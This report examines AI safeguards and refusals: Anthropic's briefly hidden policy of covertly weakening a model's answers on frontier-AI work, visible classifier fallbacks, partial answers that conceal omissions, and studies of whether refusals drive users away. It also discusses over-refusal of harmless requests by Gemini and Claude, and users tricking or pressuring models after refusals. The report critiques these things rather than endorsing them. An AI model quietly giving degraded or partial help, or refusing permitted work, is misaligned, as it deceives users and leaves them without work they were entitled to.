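In its launch announcement of 9 June, Anthropic described new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in under 5% of sessions, and the company promised to inform the user every time. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

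Anthropic left another safeguard out of the announcement and described it only in the model's 319-page system card. It applied to requests for help building frontier AI models, such as work on the infrastructure that trains them. According to the original passage, which Interconnects quotes, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective. The possible methods included changing the prompt and using "steering vectors", which shift a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The user would see no sign that the answer had been deliberately weakened.

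In the system card, Anthropic explained that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also work against people willing to break the terms.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models and writes Interconnects, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and thought it would support the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. In Lee and See's terms, both questioned the company's purpose rather than the model's performance.

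Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while holding back everyone else. Telling users when an answer is blocked would not resolve that complaint. These critics were prominent specialists, several of whom work in the restricted field, so their reaction doesn't show how many ordinary users lost trust.

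On 10 June, Anthropic told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, quotes the company's fuller explanation to developers. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust and takes longer to build. A hidden one could also be narrower, with very few false positives. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

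### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic soon suspended access to Fable 5 for a different reason, after a *jailbreak* (a way round a model's safeguards) prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the model had returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

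The biology safeguard overblocked most obviously, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The company reasoned that waiting for a precise classifier would delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People asking about lab results or symptoms would now usually get an answer from Fable 5 itself.

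If the new classifier still catches what it should, about six in seven of the earlier biology fallbacks affected requests that Anthropic now considers safe for Fable 5 to answer. Some of the people who sent those requests would have learned from the notice that they weren't getting the model they had chosen. They couldn't have known this if the fallbacks had been hidden.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the 1 September release of Fable 5.1 as both a response to customers' concerns and a technical upgrade. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per Claude Code session than before. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to start letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier had become at telling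 harmless requests from harmful ones.

The current model, Fable 5.2, keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company has also expanded the programmes that give vetted organisations access to the less restricted Mythos 5.2. The table, based on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, shows what happens to a flagged request.

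| Type of request | What happens in Anthropic's apps |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could serve good or bad purposes, such as virology or drug design | Opus 5 answers |
| A narrow set of tasks in frontier AI development | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | No model answers |

When a flagged request falls back to a weaker model, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, and they decide what to do next. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes similar arrangements for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and states that "All fallbacks are transparent".

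Notices matter even more because the user may not have written the content that triggered the classifier. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Without a notice, a person who asks for a summary of a long document might not realize that one page of it caused the whole conversation to move to another model.

### When the notice doesn't reach the user

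Many people use Claude through another company's product, which connects to the model through the API. When a request is flagged, the API by default returns a refusal with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The product's developer can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, describes what happens when a classifier blocks a request and a weaker model answers instead. If a product displays answers as they are written and the block comes before any text appears, nothing at the start of the answer marks the switch. A record that comes with the finished response still identifies which model answered, so the developer can always find out, but users learn of the switch only if the developer chooses to show it.

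*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how Claude Code recorded fallbacks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the text of the answer. Even professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. Anthropic's safeguards were visible in that it published this information, but someone reading only the answers could have mistaken Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's.

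### What a fallback costs

How much users lose from a fallback depends on how much better the stronger model is at the task and how often the classifier triggers one. The next table combines scores that Anthropic published with scores from the testing company Vals AI, which The Batch reported. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering flagged tasks | Fable 5, with flagged tasks counted as failures | Opus 4.8 alone |
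|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3% | 80.0% | – | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 88.0% | 84.3% | – | 82.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.1% | 93.2% | 55.6% | – |
| Vals Index (a mix of work tasks) | – | 75.1% | 74.9% | – |

The safeguards barely lowered Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, where they interrupted about a fifth of attempts, they removed roughly 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. That figure is imprecise because it rests on differences of a few points on a test with 89 tasks. The science scores support Anthropic's claim that a fallback is better than a refusal. Opus 4.8 answered most of the flagged questions correctly, while refusals would have lowered the score by almost 38 points.

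Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, gives the clearest figures for what a user loses when a task is diverted to another model. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggest that the diverted tasks were not harder. It passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 had handled alone and 24.0% of both groups combined.

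A fallback therefore seems to have reduced the success rate by about five percentage points, or more than a fifth of the successes a user might have expected. This estimate is rough because The Batch reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but the combined pass rate of 22.0% would fit a share nearer 15%.

No comparable figures exist for the hidden safeguard. It was designed to make answers worse, and users had no log where they could check for it.

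### What users can do with a notice

Suppose an engineer asks for code to train a model across many computers, and the code runs slowly. If she knows that a weaker model wrote it, she can check it more carefully or use another assistant. Otherwise, she may spend an afternoon looking for her own mistake, or conclude that her design was bad and abandon it. In that case, a refusal would have been better for her, for the same reason that an abstention is safer than a believable hallucination.

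A notice also lets users appeal. Anthropic asks people to report requests that it blocked wrongly and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. Professionals whose work often triggers the classifiers can apply for verified access. When a safeguard is hidden, users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed, so the developer has less information for correcting them. Anthropic based its statement that hidden safeguards would have very few false positives on its own testing, and affected users couldn't dispute it because they didn't know they were affected.

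The broadest argument for disclosure is that hidden changes give users reason to doubt even unchanged answers. How much doubt is reasonable depends on who is asking. Suppose a model gives poor answers to 5% of requests on its own, and a hidden safeguard weakens the answers to another 0.03%, which was Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5. Out of 10,000 requests, about 500 would get an ordinary poor answer and 3 a weakened one, so the chance that the safeguard caused an average user's poor answer is about 0.6%.

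Suppose the safeguard weakens the answers to 20% of a specialist's requests. Out of 10,000 requests, that makes 2,000 poor answers. The model also answers 5% of the other 8,000 poorly, which adds 400, so the safeguard causes about 83% of the poor answers. The specialist has good reason to suspect it when an answer is poor, while most people have very little. But users who can't see the safeguard can't tell which group they are in, so some will worry needlessly and others will trust the model too much.

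Anthropic had disclosed its policy in the system card. Like a general warning under the chat window, the disclosure gave readers a reason to doubt the answers but didn't identify which ones the policy affected.

The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out in Anthropic's defence that nobody had to use Fable 5, and that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same conditions as before. This is a fair reply to people who disliked the visible fallbacks, because they could compare the two models and choose. It is a weaker defence of the hidden limit, because users need to know how each model will handle their requests to choose between them, and Anthropic deliberately withheld that information for some requests.

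### Why a hidden safeguard can be narrower

One argument for hiding a safeguard is that doing so could reduce the number of people it affects by mistake. When a block is visible, people with bad intentions can learn from it. A developer who expects this has to make the safeguard broader, so that it also applies to more harmless requests.

Whether that is a good exchange for those people depends on how much worse a hidden mistake is than a visible one. Let *v* be the number of harmless requests that a visible safeguard flags and *h* the smaller number that a hidden one flags. If each visible mistake costs the user *a* and each hidden mistake costs *b*, the visible safeguard does less damage when:

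*v* × *a* < *h* × *b*

If a visible safeguard flags three times as many harmless requests as a hidden one, it is still the better choice as long as each hidden mistake does more than three times as much harm as a visible one. The engineer who loses an afternoon to a hidden mistake would have lost only the five minutes it takes to try another assistant if the mistake had been visible, a difference of far more than three times. For someone who wanted slightly better wording, the two mistakes might do about the same harm. This comparison leaves out the doubt that a hidden safeguard casts on other answers, which is another reason to prefer a visible one.

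Anthropic's own choices weaken the argument for hiding safeguards from users. The company considered misuse in cybersecurity and biology serious enough to justify very broad classifiers, and it expected determined attacks on them, yet it made those safeguards visible from the first day. They evidently remained workable, although visibility made them broader at first. Anthropic later narrowed them and kept the notices.

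The safeguard on AI development seems to have followed a similar course. Anthropic says its false positive rates in September 2026 were lowest for frontier AI development, biology and distillation. It gives no figures, and even the lowest rates may be high. But if making the safeguard visible to users did add false positives, they don't appear to have left it less precise than the others.

Companies can also make probing harder without hiding anything. In June, Anthropic didn't charge API customers for the input when it blocked a request before the model started writing. It now charges for such blocks when they concern biology, distillation or frontier AI development, and says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. But customers it blocks by mistake also pay.

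### Partial answers that don't admit it

An assistant's reply can also conceal a limit if it complies with only part of a request and doesn't say so. People in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues preferred this to any open refusal, but the objections to the hidden limit on Fable 5 apply here too.

Suppose the woman with the ibuprofen question gets several paragraphs about painkillers and blood pressure, but no dose. She will notice that the dose is missing because she asked for it, but she may not realise that the assistant withheld it. She might conclude that no standard dose exists for people like her mother. If she had asked more generally what to watch out for, she might mistake an incomplete list of dangers for a complete one.

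The argument about probing is weaker for partial answers than for classifiers. A person who wants a particular dangerous detail can see that it is missing, whether or not the assistant says so. An assistant that doesn't disclose the omission mainly misleads people who know too little about the subject to notice it, and they are often the ones who most need to look elsewhere.

An assistant can give the same partial answer and say that it is partial. It could tell the woman about the effect on blood pressure and add that it has left out the dose, which a pharmacist can give her. GPT-5 did this in its reply to the question about a pyrotechnic charge. Zheng and colleagues didn't include a partial answer in which the assistant said it had left something out, so their results can't show how much of the approval would remain if users were told.

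An assistant should give the user an explanation when it has held back something they asked for, or something that would change what they do next. It doesn't need to mention every omission, because all answers leave something out and a reply that listed each missing detail would be unreadable.

### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models' behavior that treat withholding information as dishonest in some cases. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should not mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It should also be open about its abilities and actions, especially where users might be surprised. A business that builds a product on the model can't instruct it to lie to users, although the assistant may keep the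 business's private instructions confidential.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should make it clear when it decides not to help with all or part of a task. It must not hand over a watered-down result while pretending to have done its best. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons, but it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere. A business that deploys Claude can't switch off this last requirement.

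Giving a partial answer without saying so would often break the rules in either document. The constitution is stricter about admitting that help is incomplete than about explaining why. This is a sensible compromise between disclosure and security, because users only need to know that an answer is incomplete to look for help elsewhere, while a detailed reason may be more useful to an attacker.

These rules govern the model's own behavior, however, and Anthropic imposed the hidden limit on Fable 5 from outside. Claude would have violated its constitution if it had decided by itself to give a researcher worse code and say nothing, and the company's limit produced the same result. A user who receives the weakened code has no reason to care whether the model or the company was responsible, so a promise of honesty is worth much more if it also covers the classifiers and other systems around the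 model.

### When ChatGPT changed models mid-conversation

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in September 2025. Early that month, it announced that ChatGPT would begin sending some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to models that reason before they answer. Later that month, people who had chosen the older model GPT-4o noticed that some replies came from another model.

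Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X that the system chose the model separately for each message, that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Many users were not satisfied. Subscribers complained that they were paying for one model and getting another, and some felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children.

OpenAI sent the messages to a model it considered better suited to them, so this was not a fallback in the sense used for Fable 5. A user in distress may well have received a safer reply. But many people valued GPT-4o for its manner, and for them a more careful model with a different tone was a loss. The complaints came from people who chose to post online, so they show what upset users but not how common the feeling was.

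Telling users about a switch to another model only when they ask is a weak form of disclosure, because they have to suspect the switch before they can ask about it. The users who complained had recognised the switch from the change in tone before anyone explained it. A short notice with the first switched message could have given the reason immediately, but it would need careful wording. Someone who has just described a painful experience might read "we have moved you to another model" as the kind of rejection described by Tang and colleagues' interviewees.

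## Do refusals and interruptions make people stop using an assistant?

A refusal makes some people end the conversation. In the best available data, refusals cut the chance that a user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points for about half of the models and had no clear effect for the rest. It is much less certain whether people later cancel a subscription or switch to a rival, because few public datasets follow them beyond one conversation.

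### From a missed expectation to a decision to leave

In 2001, Anol Bhattacherjee adapted a marketing theory about repeat purchases to explain why people keep using software. *Expectation Confirmation Theory* describes his *expectation-confirmation model*, in which people compare their experience with what they expected. The better the match, the more satisfied they are and the more useful they think the software is. Thinking it is useful also adds to their satisfaction. Both affect whether they intend to keep using the software, but satisfaction has the stronger effect.

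In this model, a refusal can affect both whether the assistant meets expectations and how useful it is. The woman who wants an ibuprofen dose for her mother expects an answer, so a refusal disappoints her, and the assistant is less useful to her because she still doesn't have the dose. If she had known that the assistant avoids medical questions, she might have been less disappointed, but the assistant would have been no more useful. An unwanted interruption can similarly annoy someone who expected to work undisturbed, and it takes up their time.

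Critics point out that the underlying theory treats expectations as fixed, although they change with experience. People who often get refusals may come to expect them and complain less. They may also stop asking certain questions, so fewer complaints could mean that people are using the assistant for fewer things.

Researchers also disagree about how expectations and experience combine. *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research* (2014) compares six accounts. In one, *assimilation*, people's judgements move towards what they expected, so an assistant's good reputation would soften the effect of a refusal. In another, *contrast*, people exaggerate the gap between what they expected and what they experienced, so a good reputation would worsen the effect.

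Enjoyment matters more than usefulness for software that people use for pleasure, so a restriction can remove their main reason for paying. After Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, its former head of AI told Reuters that the company had embraced such content once it realised this could increase subscriptions (*What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, 2023). Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, disputed that the company had lured users with promises of sex.

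The original model ends with the intention to continue, and a later version added conditions that make use easier or harder. These conditions can keep an annoyed person using an assistant. For example, someone who has made Gemini the main assistant on their phone has to change a setting to get rid of it. Other people who were never dissatisfied leave because the price went up or a friend recommended something else.

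Intention and behaviour can even move in opposite directions. In experiments that Kireyev cites, companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with emotionally manipulative messages. These messages kept people in the conversation longer but also made them more inclined to quit the app.

### The fall in Gemini's rating

In late August 2026, users of Google's Gemini app began reporting that it refused harmless requests. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an anonymous post on the blog The AI Downside, links the refusals to an update from around 26 August. Users complained that the app blocked fiction containing blood or injury, and one said it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. According to the post, the app's Play Store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

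This figure is weak evidence. The blog post attributes it to MWM, a company that tracks app reviews, but the post's dating is careless elsewhere. It dates a user's report on the filters to 9 August in one place and 9 September in another, and 9 September is the day after the post was published.

The figure probably isn't the app's overall rating either. AppGoblin's *Google Gemini* lists an average of 4.57 from 40.7 million Play Store ratings that summer, with about 646,000 new ratings a week. If every rating counted equally, lowering that average to 3.86 would take about 10 million one-star ratings, which would take more than three months to arrive at the usual pace. The blog post appeared less than two weeks after the update.

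The reports in MWM's *Market intelligence* typically compare a new version's reviews with the previous version's. The 3.86 is therefore probably the average rating from people who reviewed the app after the update, and angry users are more likely to write a review.

Gemini's review scores had fallen by almost as much in June, though filter changes were not the main complaint then. MWM's *Google Gemini v1.2026.2171801 Fuels User Backlash with Increased AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports a drop from 3.66 to 2.87 on iPhones. Reviewers complained about false answers, missing image-editing tools and a layout problem in Arabic. Yet AppFollow's *Google Gemini*, which lists an update from 23 September, shows an overall rating of 4.7 on Apple's US store.

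Later complaints are even harder to attribute to the filters. Walker (2026) reports in *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* that in October Google stopped giving free users its newer models and removed the Pro models from its $4.99 plan. A few weeks later, over 60% of more than 1,200 voters in a reader poll thought Gemini had got worse in recent months (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*). Those voters may have been thinking of refusals or of losing a better model. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a post on Google's developer forum, one user complains about filters, usage limits and poor system instructions together.

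None of these sources measures how many people left. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) reported that the app had passed a billion monthly users, but this doesn't show that the stricter filters did no harm. The filters arrived at the end of the month, and an app with about 146 million installs in four weeks could lose several million annoyed users and still grow.

Individual complaints can at least show how people weigh refusals against other things. In *I used to love Claude, but the latest models are slowly ruining it*, Grush (2026) describes asking Claude to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. Claude refused even after he explained that the story was fiction, then accepted the same prompts in a new conversation, and he found this inconsistency worse than the refusal.

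Grush had already considered moving to Gemini because it was better value, but had hesitated because Claude was better at following long conversations. If he had left, a record of his cancellation wouldn't have shown how much the refusals contributed. In a poll attached to his article, 36% of 168 voters found Claude far too preachy and 39% had had no problems, but people who read an article about Claude getting worse are unlikely to be typical users.

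### Surveys about wanting to continue

Surveys reach people who don't post complaints, but they measure only what people say, as do the ratings of future use in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

Texas A&M's *Research finds hotel booking chatbots can ‘creep out’ customers* summarises a survey of 340 UK adults who had booked hotels through chatbots. The researchers measured how strongly people associated three flaws with "creepiness". All three made people more uncomfortable. Inaccuracy had the strongest effect, more than four times that of "incredibility" (whether the chatbot seems believable or deceptive).

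According to the press release, this discomfort reduced willingness to keep using the chatbot by nearly 38%. The figure refers to willingness, not to the share of customers who left. The researchers used a method that produces *path coefficients*, which describe how strongly two survey scores are related. The press release may have turned a coefficient of −0.38 into a percentage, which would be misleading. Such a coefficient would mean that people whose discomfort was one standard deviation higher were 0.38 standard deviations less willing to continue, not that willingness fell by 38%.

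The survey was also not an experiment. Someone who had a bad booking experience may remember the chatbot as inaccurate, creepy and not worth using again, even if the inaccuracy didn't cause the other two impressions. None of the three flaws was a refusal as such, although the lead researcher, Babak Taheri, mentions chatbots that dodge questions.

The result on inaccuracy still helps in interpreting Nahar and colleagues' finding that people were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions. Their participants could only guess which answers were false, but a hotel guest learns that a quoted price was wrong when the bill arrives. After discovering such an error, people may no longer prefer any answer to none.

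Telling customers at the start that they were talking to an AI weakened the link between inaccuracy and discomfort, perhaps because people blamed the technology's limits instead of suspecting deception. But it strengthened the link between lack of credibility and discomfort.

### Why records of who leaves can mislead

A company could compare how many people stop using its assistant after a refusal with how many stop without one. The comparison would be easy to get wrong, because heavy users get more refusals and are also less likely to leave.

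Suppose an assistant has 1,000 light users, who each make 5 requests a month, and 1,000 heavy users, who each make 200. If it refuses 1% of requests at random, about 5% of light users and 87% of heavy users are refused at least once in a month. Suppose also that refusals have no effect on whether people leave, and that 20% of light users and 2% of heavy users leave each month for other reasons. About 3% of the people who were refused would leave, compared with 18% of those who weren't, so refusals would appear to make people more likely to stay.

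The subject of the request can bias the comparison the other way, because people who send risky requests are more likely to stop after one reply, whatever it is. In the logs of Koala-13b, an early open model, the share of people who continued was 21 percentage points lower after refusals than after other replies. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the gap shrank to 3 points, which could have been due to chance.

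Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret. If an assistant becomes stricter in the same month that a rival releases a better model or cuts its price, either change could explain why people leave. News coverage can also drive away people who have never been refused. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for another reason shortly after the protests about the model, so a fall in its use that June wouldn't show that the protests made people leave.

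### What people do straight after a refusal

Kireyev avoids many of these problems by using the randomness in how models reply. In one set of logs, ten conversations began with the same request for an episode, based on the Disney film *Encanto*, in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and answered once. Because the requests were identical, chance largely decided which conversations got a refusal.

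The aim is to estimate the effect on the people the model refused:

effect = average of (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) among refused conversations

Here *Y*₁ is 1 if the user sends another message after the refusal and 0 if not, and *Y*₀ is the value for the same user if the model had answered. Nobody can observe *Y*₀, so Kireyev estimated it from similar requests that the model answered. For one refused *Encanto* request, he estimated a 29% chance that the user would have sent another message after an answer. The user left, which counts as evidence that the refusal made them less likely to continue. Averaging these comparisons over thousands of conversations gives the overall effect.

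The conversations came from two free services popular with enthusiasts and testers: LMSYS, which let people try many models, and WildChat, which offered OpenAI's models. Kireyev looked only at requests in which OpenAI's moderation tool detected at least a slight sign of risk. WildChat supplied both a general sample and one with extra risky requests. The table gives the 13 results precise enough for the main analysis.

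| Model | Source | Change in the chance of another message (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
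| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

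A fall of 13.4 points is substantial because only about 36% to 41% of people sent another message after the November 2023 model answered them. If the people it refused would otherwise have continued at that rate, about a third of those who would have sent another message stopped because of the refusal.

The figures probably understate how many people a refusal puts off, because many of those who stayed were still trying to get their answer. Of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the follow-up messages were empty. Sending an empty message made the model reply again, often with what it had refused before.

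The GPT-4 results tentatively suggest that people get used to refusals. The March 2023 model refused 11% of the riskiest requests, the November model 42% and the January 2024 model 26%, while the negative effect of each refusal shrank with each release. That would fit the expectation-confirmation model, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the users and the wording of the refusals may also have changed.

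The effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. The drop after a GPT-4o refusal was 7.6 points in the general sample but 2.9 in the risky one. For the November 2023 model, the drop was 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones, which fits the experiments in which people disliked brief refusals most. However, length wasn't assigned at random, so the requests that got short refusals may have differed from those that got long ones.

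Anything that affects both whether the model refuses and how patient the user is could distort the results if the measures of content and risk don't account for it. When a second classifier identified the refusals, the three GPT-4 effects remained clear, but the one for Vicuna-13b could have been due to chance.

The study's biggest gap on unjustified refusals is that it doesn't analyse them separately. The requests ranged from harmless fiction to attempts to break the model's safeguards, and someone with an innocent question may react quite differently from someone testing those safeguards. The logs also end in 2025, and people trying out models on a free site have less reason to stay than subscribers with months of saved conversations.

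### Whether people come back

There appears to be no public measurement of how many people close an account, cancel a subscription or switch assistants because of a refusal. Some studies measure departures after similar problems. Kireyev cites 2020 research on a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer.

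Those numbers leave out the people who stayed. If 10,000 customers each had one failure and 100 never returned, every departure would have followed a single failure, but 99% of customers would have stayed. The logs that Ammari and colleagues collected cover the same students for months, but 36 students are too few to separate the effect of a refusal from the effects of exams, holidays and changes to ChatGPT.

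Companies could get a clearer answer by running a randomised trial on a live service. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment that gave some users of a chatbot platform a more personal, relationship-oriented assistant. Those users started about 7% more sessions. The change led more people to return if they came to socialise and, to a lesser extent, if they had tasks to complete, but had no clear effect on later visits by people exploring a subject. Refusals might also affect these groups differently.

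Kireyev points out that testing whether to refuse is ethically difficult, because the company would have to answer some risky requests on purpose. Testing how refusals are worded avoids this problem. A company could also give a more precise filter to a random half of its users first and compare how many in each half return.

Such a trial needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* in the share *p* who return, each group needs roughly this many:

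16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

If 80% of users normally return within a month and the new wording changes that by one percentage point, a study needs about 25,600 people in each group to detect the difference. A large assistant has many times that number of users, but most of the experiments on refusals had a few hundred participants.

Data on whether interruptions make people leave are even scarcer. In the logs used for *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an AI companion sent 441 unprompted messages, and people answered 92 of them within an hour. The other 79% may have been unwelcome, or people may have been asleep or at work. The reply logs don't show whether anyone stopped using the companion because of the messages.

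People can often turn off interruptions and keep using the assistant. Most Claude Code users, for example, have turned off at least some permission prompts. Users usually can't turn off refusals, and may only be able to avoid them by rephrasing the request or going elsewhere. This is a reason to expect refusals to drive away more people than interruptions that users can turn off, but no study seems to have compared the two.

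### When the buyer isn't the user

In an organisation, the people who choose an assistant often aren't the ones whose requests it refuses. A legal or security department may see strict safeguards as a reason to buy, because they reduce the risk that an employee misuses the assistant or a customer gets a dangerous answer. Employees mostly notice the requests it blocks.

Suppose a stricter assistant wrongly blocks some requests, and each of a company's 1,000 employees loses five minutes a month as a result. That adds up to 1,000 hours a year, or $60,000 at $60 an hour. If a serious incident would cost $3 million, the stricter assistant is worth using when it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than two percentage points. A virology laboratory might reach the opposite conclusion, because the blocks would affect its main work.

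The expectation-confirmation model fits such purchases less well. *Expectation Confirmation Theory* mentions that employees may hide their real expectations because they worry about what managers and colleagues will think. A staff survey could therefore report satisfaction with an assistant that employees find frustrating.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can lose customers over refusals they can't adjust. They can switch suppliers, but as Kireyev notes, this also changes the product's abilities, style, speed and cost, so they still wouldn't know how much the refusals had mattered.

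There appears to be no public comparison of how often organisations buy, renew or drop assistants with stricter and looser safeguards. Renewals alone would be a poor measure of use, because a company may keep an assistant that comes bundled with its other software even if few employees use it. An employee who keeps getting refusals may open a personal account with a rival service and put company documents into it without approval, while the company goes on paying for the stricter assistant.
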